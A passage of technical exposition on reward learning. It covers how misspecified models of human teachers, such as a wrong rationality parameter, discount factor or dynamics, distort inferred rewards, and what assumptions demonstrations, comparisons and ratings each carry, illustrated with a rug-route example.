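Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that adjusting a single number can't make the model realistic. People differ in personality and expertise; for example, a novice may be a good judge of a task that they can't demonstrate. The setting also matters, since a doctor may check information from an AI system more carefully than the average user of a phone assistant. People also change while they teach, as they get tired or come to understand the robot better.

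The last of these points has already led to new methods. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier models of imperfect people assumed their behavior stayed fixed, and instead infers the preferences of someone who is still learning. A person who has just picked up a joystick will steer better after an hour, so a reward learner with a fixed β will give too much weight to the early demonstrations or too little to the later ones.

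Lindner and El-Assady report no experiments and concede that simple models keep the learning problem manageable, which leaves open how much harm the simplification does. A good fit to the data doesn't show that the harm is small. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the maximum-entropy form of the model can explain any behaviour in which every action has some chance of happening, and that the reward it infers need not be the person's real one. For example, if someone takes the four routes 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% of the time, for whatever reason, some set of scores predicts exactly those percentages.

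Mathematical results are mixed on how much errors in the model of the human distort the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model of a demonstrator can lead to very large errors in the reward. Hong and Bhatia (2022) also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. But they identify conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model, and their tests with simulated and human data supported the theory. Under those conditions, improving the model a little is worthwhile even if it will never be perfect.

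The kind of error matters as well as its size. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the standard models of demonstrations aren't robust to a wrong discount factor. In the potential shaping example, the penalty for leaving the special square cancelled the bonus for entering it at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.8, the penalty is worth only 8 points when discounted to the moment of entry, so each visit brings a net gain of 1. A learner that wrongly assumes 0.9 would treat the rewards with and without this bonus and penalty as interchangeable, although a person who discounts at 0.8 would behave differently under them. The same paper proves a similar result for a wrong model of how the environment responds to actions.

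In a 2026 analysis by Villin and colleagues, a wrong β does less damage because it only rescales the learned reward. More generally, they show that if the expert is slightly mistaken about the aim of the task, the learned reward works in new environments about as well as the expert would. This result requires a single reward function, close to the true one, to explain the expert's behaviour in every environment. Not all mistakes meet this condition. For example, a teacher who can't steer along edges behaves like someone who hates edges, and that person's reward function may be far from the teacher's own.

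### What each type takes for granted

Comparisons between complete trajectories rely least on things the learner can't observe, because the learner has picked both options and the teacher doesn't have to plan or steer. Ghosal and colleagues note that a person's false belief about how the environment works would distort their demonstrations but not their comparison of two trajectories that have already happened. Comparisons between short clips require more assumptions, because people may judge the clips by regret instead of by the reward collected.

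Demonstrations probably require the most assumptions. To interpret one, the learner has to assume which options the teacher considered, how far ahead they looked, what they expected to happen and how well they could carry out their plan. A correction requires some of the same assumptions, and if the correction is a push, the learner also has to guess the rest of the intended trajectory. A label is easy to give, but its meaning depends on the teacher's own standard. In the formal description by Metz and colleagues, a rating stands for the same trajectory whatever the score, so the Boltzmann formula alone would make every score equally likely. The learner needs a further assumption to interpret the score. A feature question mainly requires the teacher to understand it and know their own reasons.

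Combining query types can only help if the learner's models are all correct. Skalse and colleagues prove that two types together leave less ambiguity than either alone whenever each resolves some ambiguity that the other doesn't, but they find that most types leave similar ambiguity within a single environment. If a model is wrong, the benefit depends on whether the learner allows for that possibility.

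In the earlier example, a teacher with the "Compromise" reward can't steer along the edge of the rug. They demonstrate B three times, and a learner that assumes all four routes were available becomes 88% sure of "Off the rug". The teacher then picks C over B in three comparisons, which corrects the error and raises the probability of "Compromise" to 75%. But the learner still assumes that the teacher could have shown C. If that were true, a teacher with the "Compromise" reward would show B three times with a probability of only 1 in 64. If the teacher can't follow the edge, the probability is 1 in 8. A learner that had considered this possibility would also have detected the steering problem from the conflict between the demonstrations and the comparisons.

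Mixing query types won't expose an error that affects all of them in the same way. A short-sighted teacher may show the robot a route that starts well and ends badly, then choose the same route in a comparison. The learner will treat the second answer as confirmation of the first and become more confident in the wrong reward.
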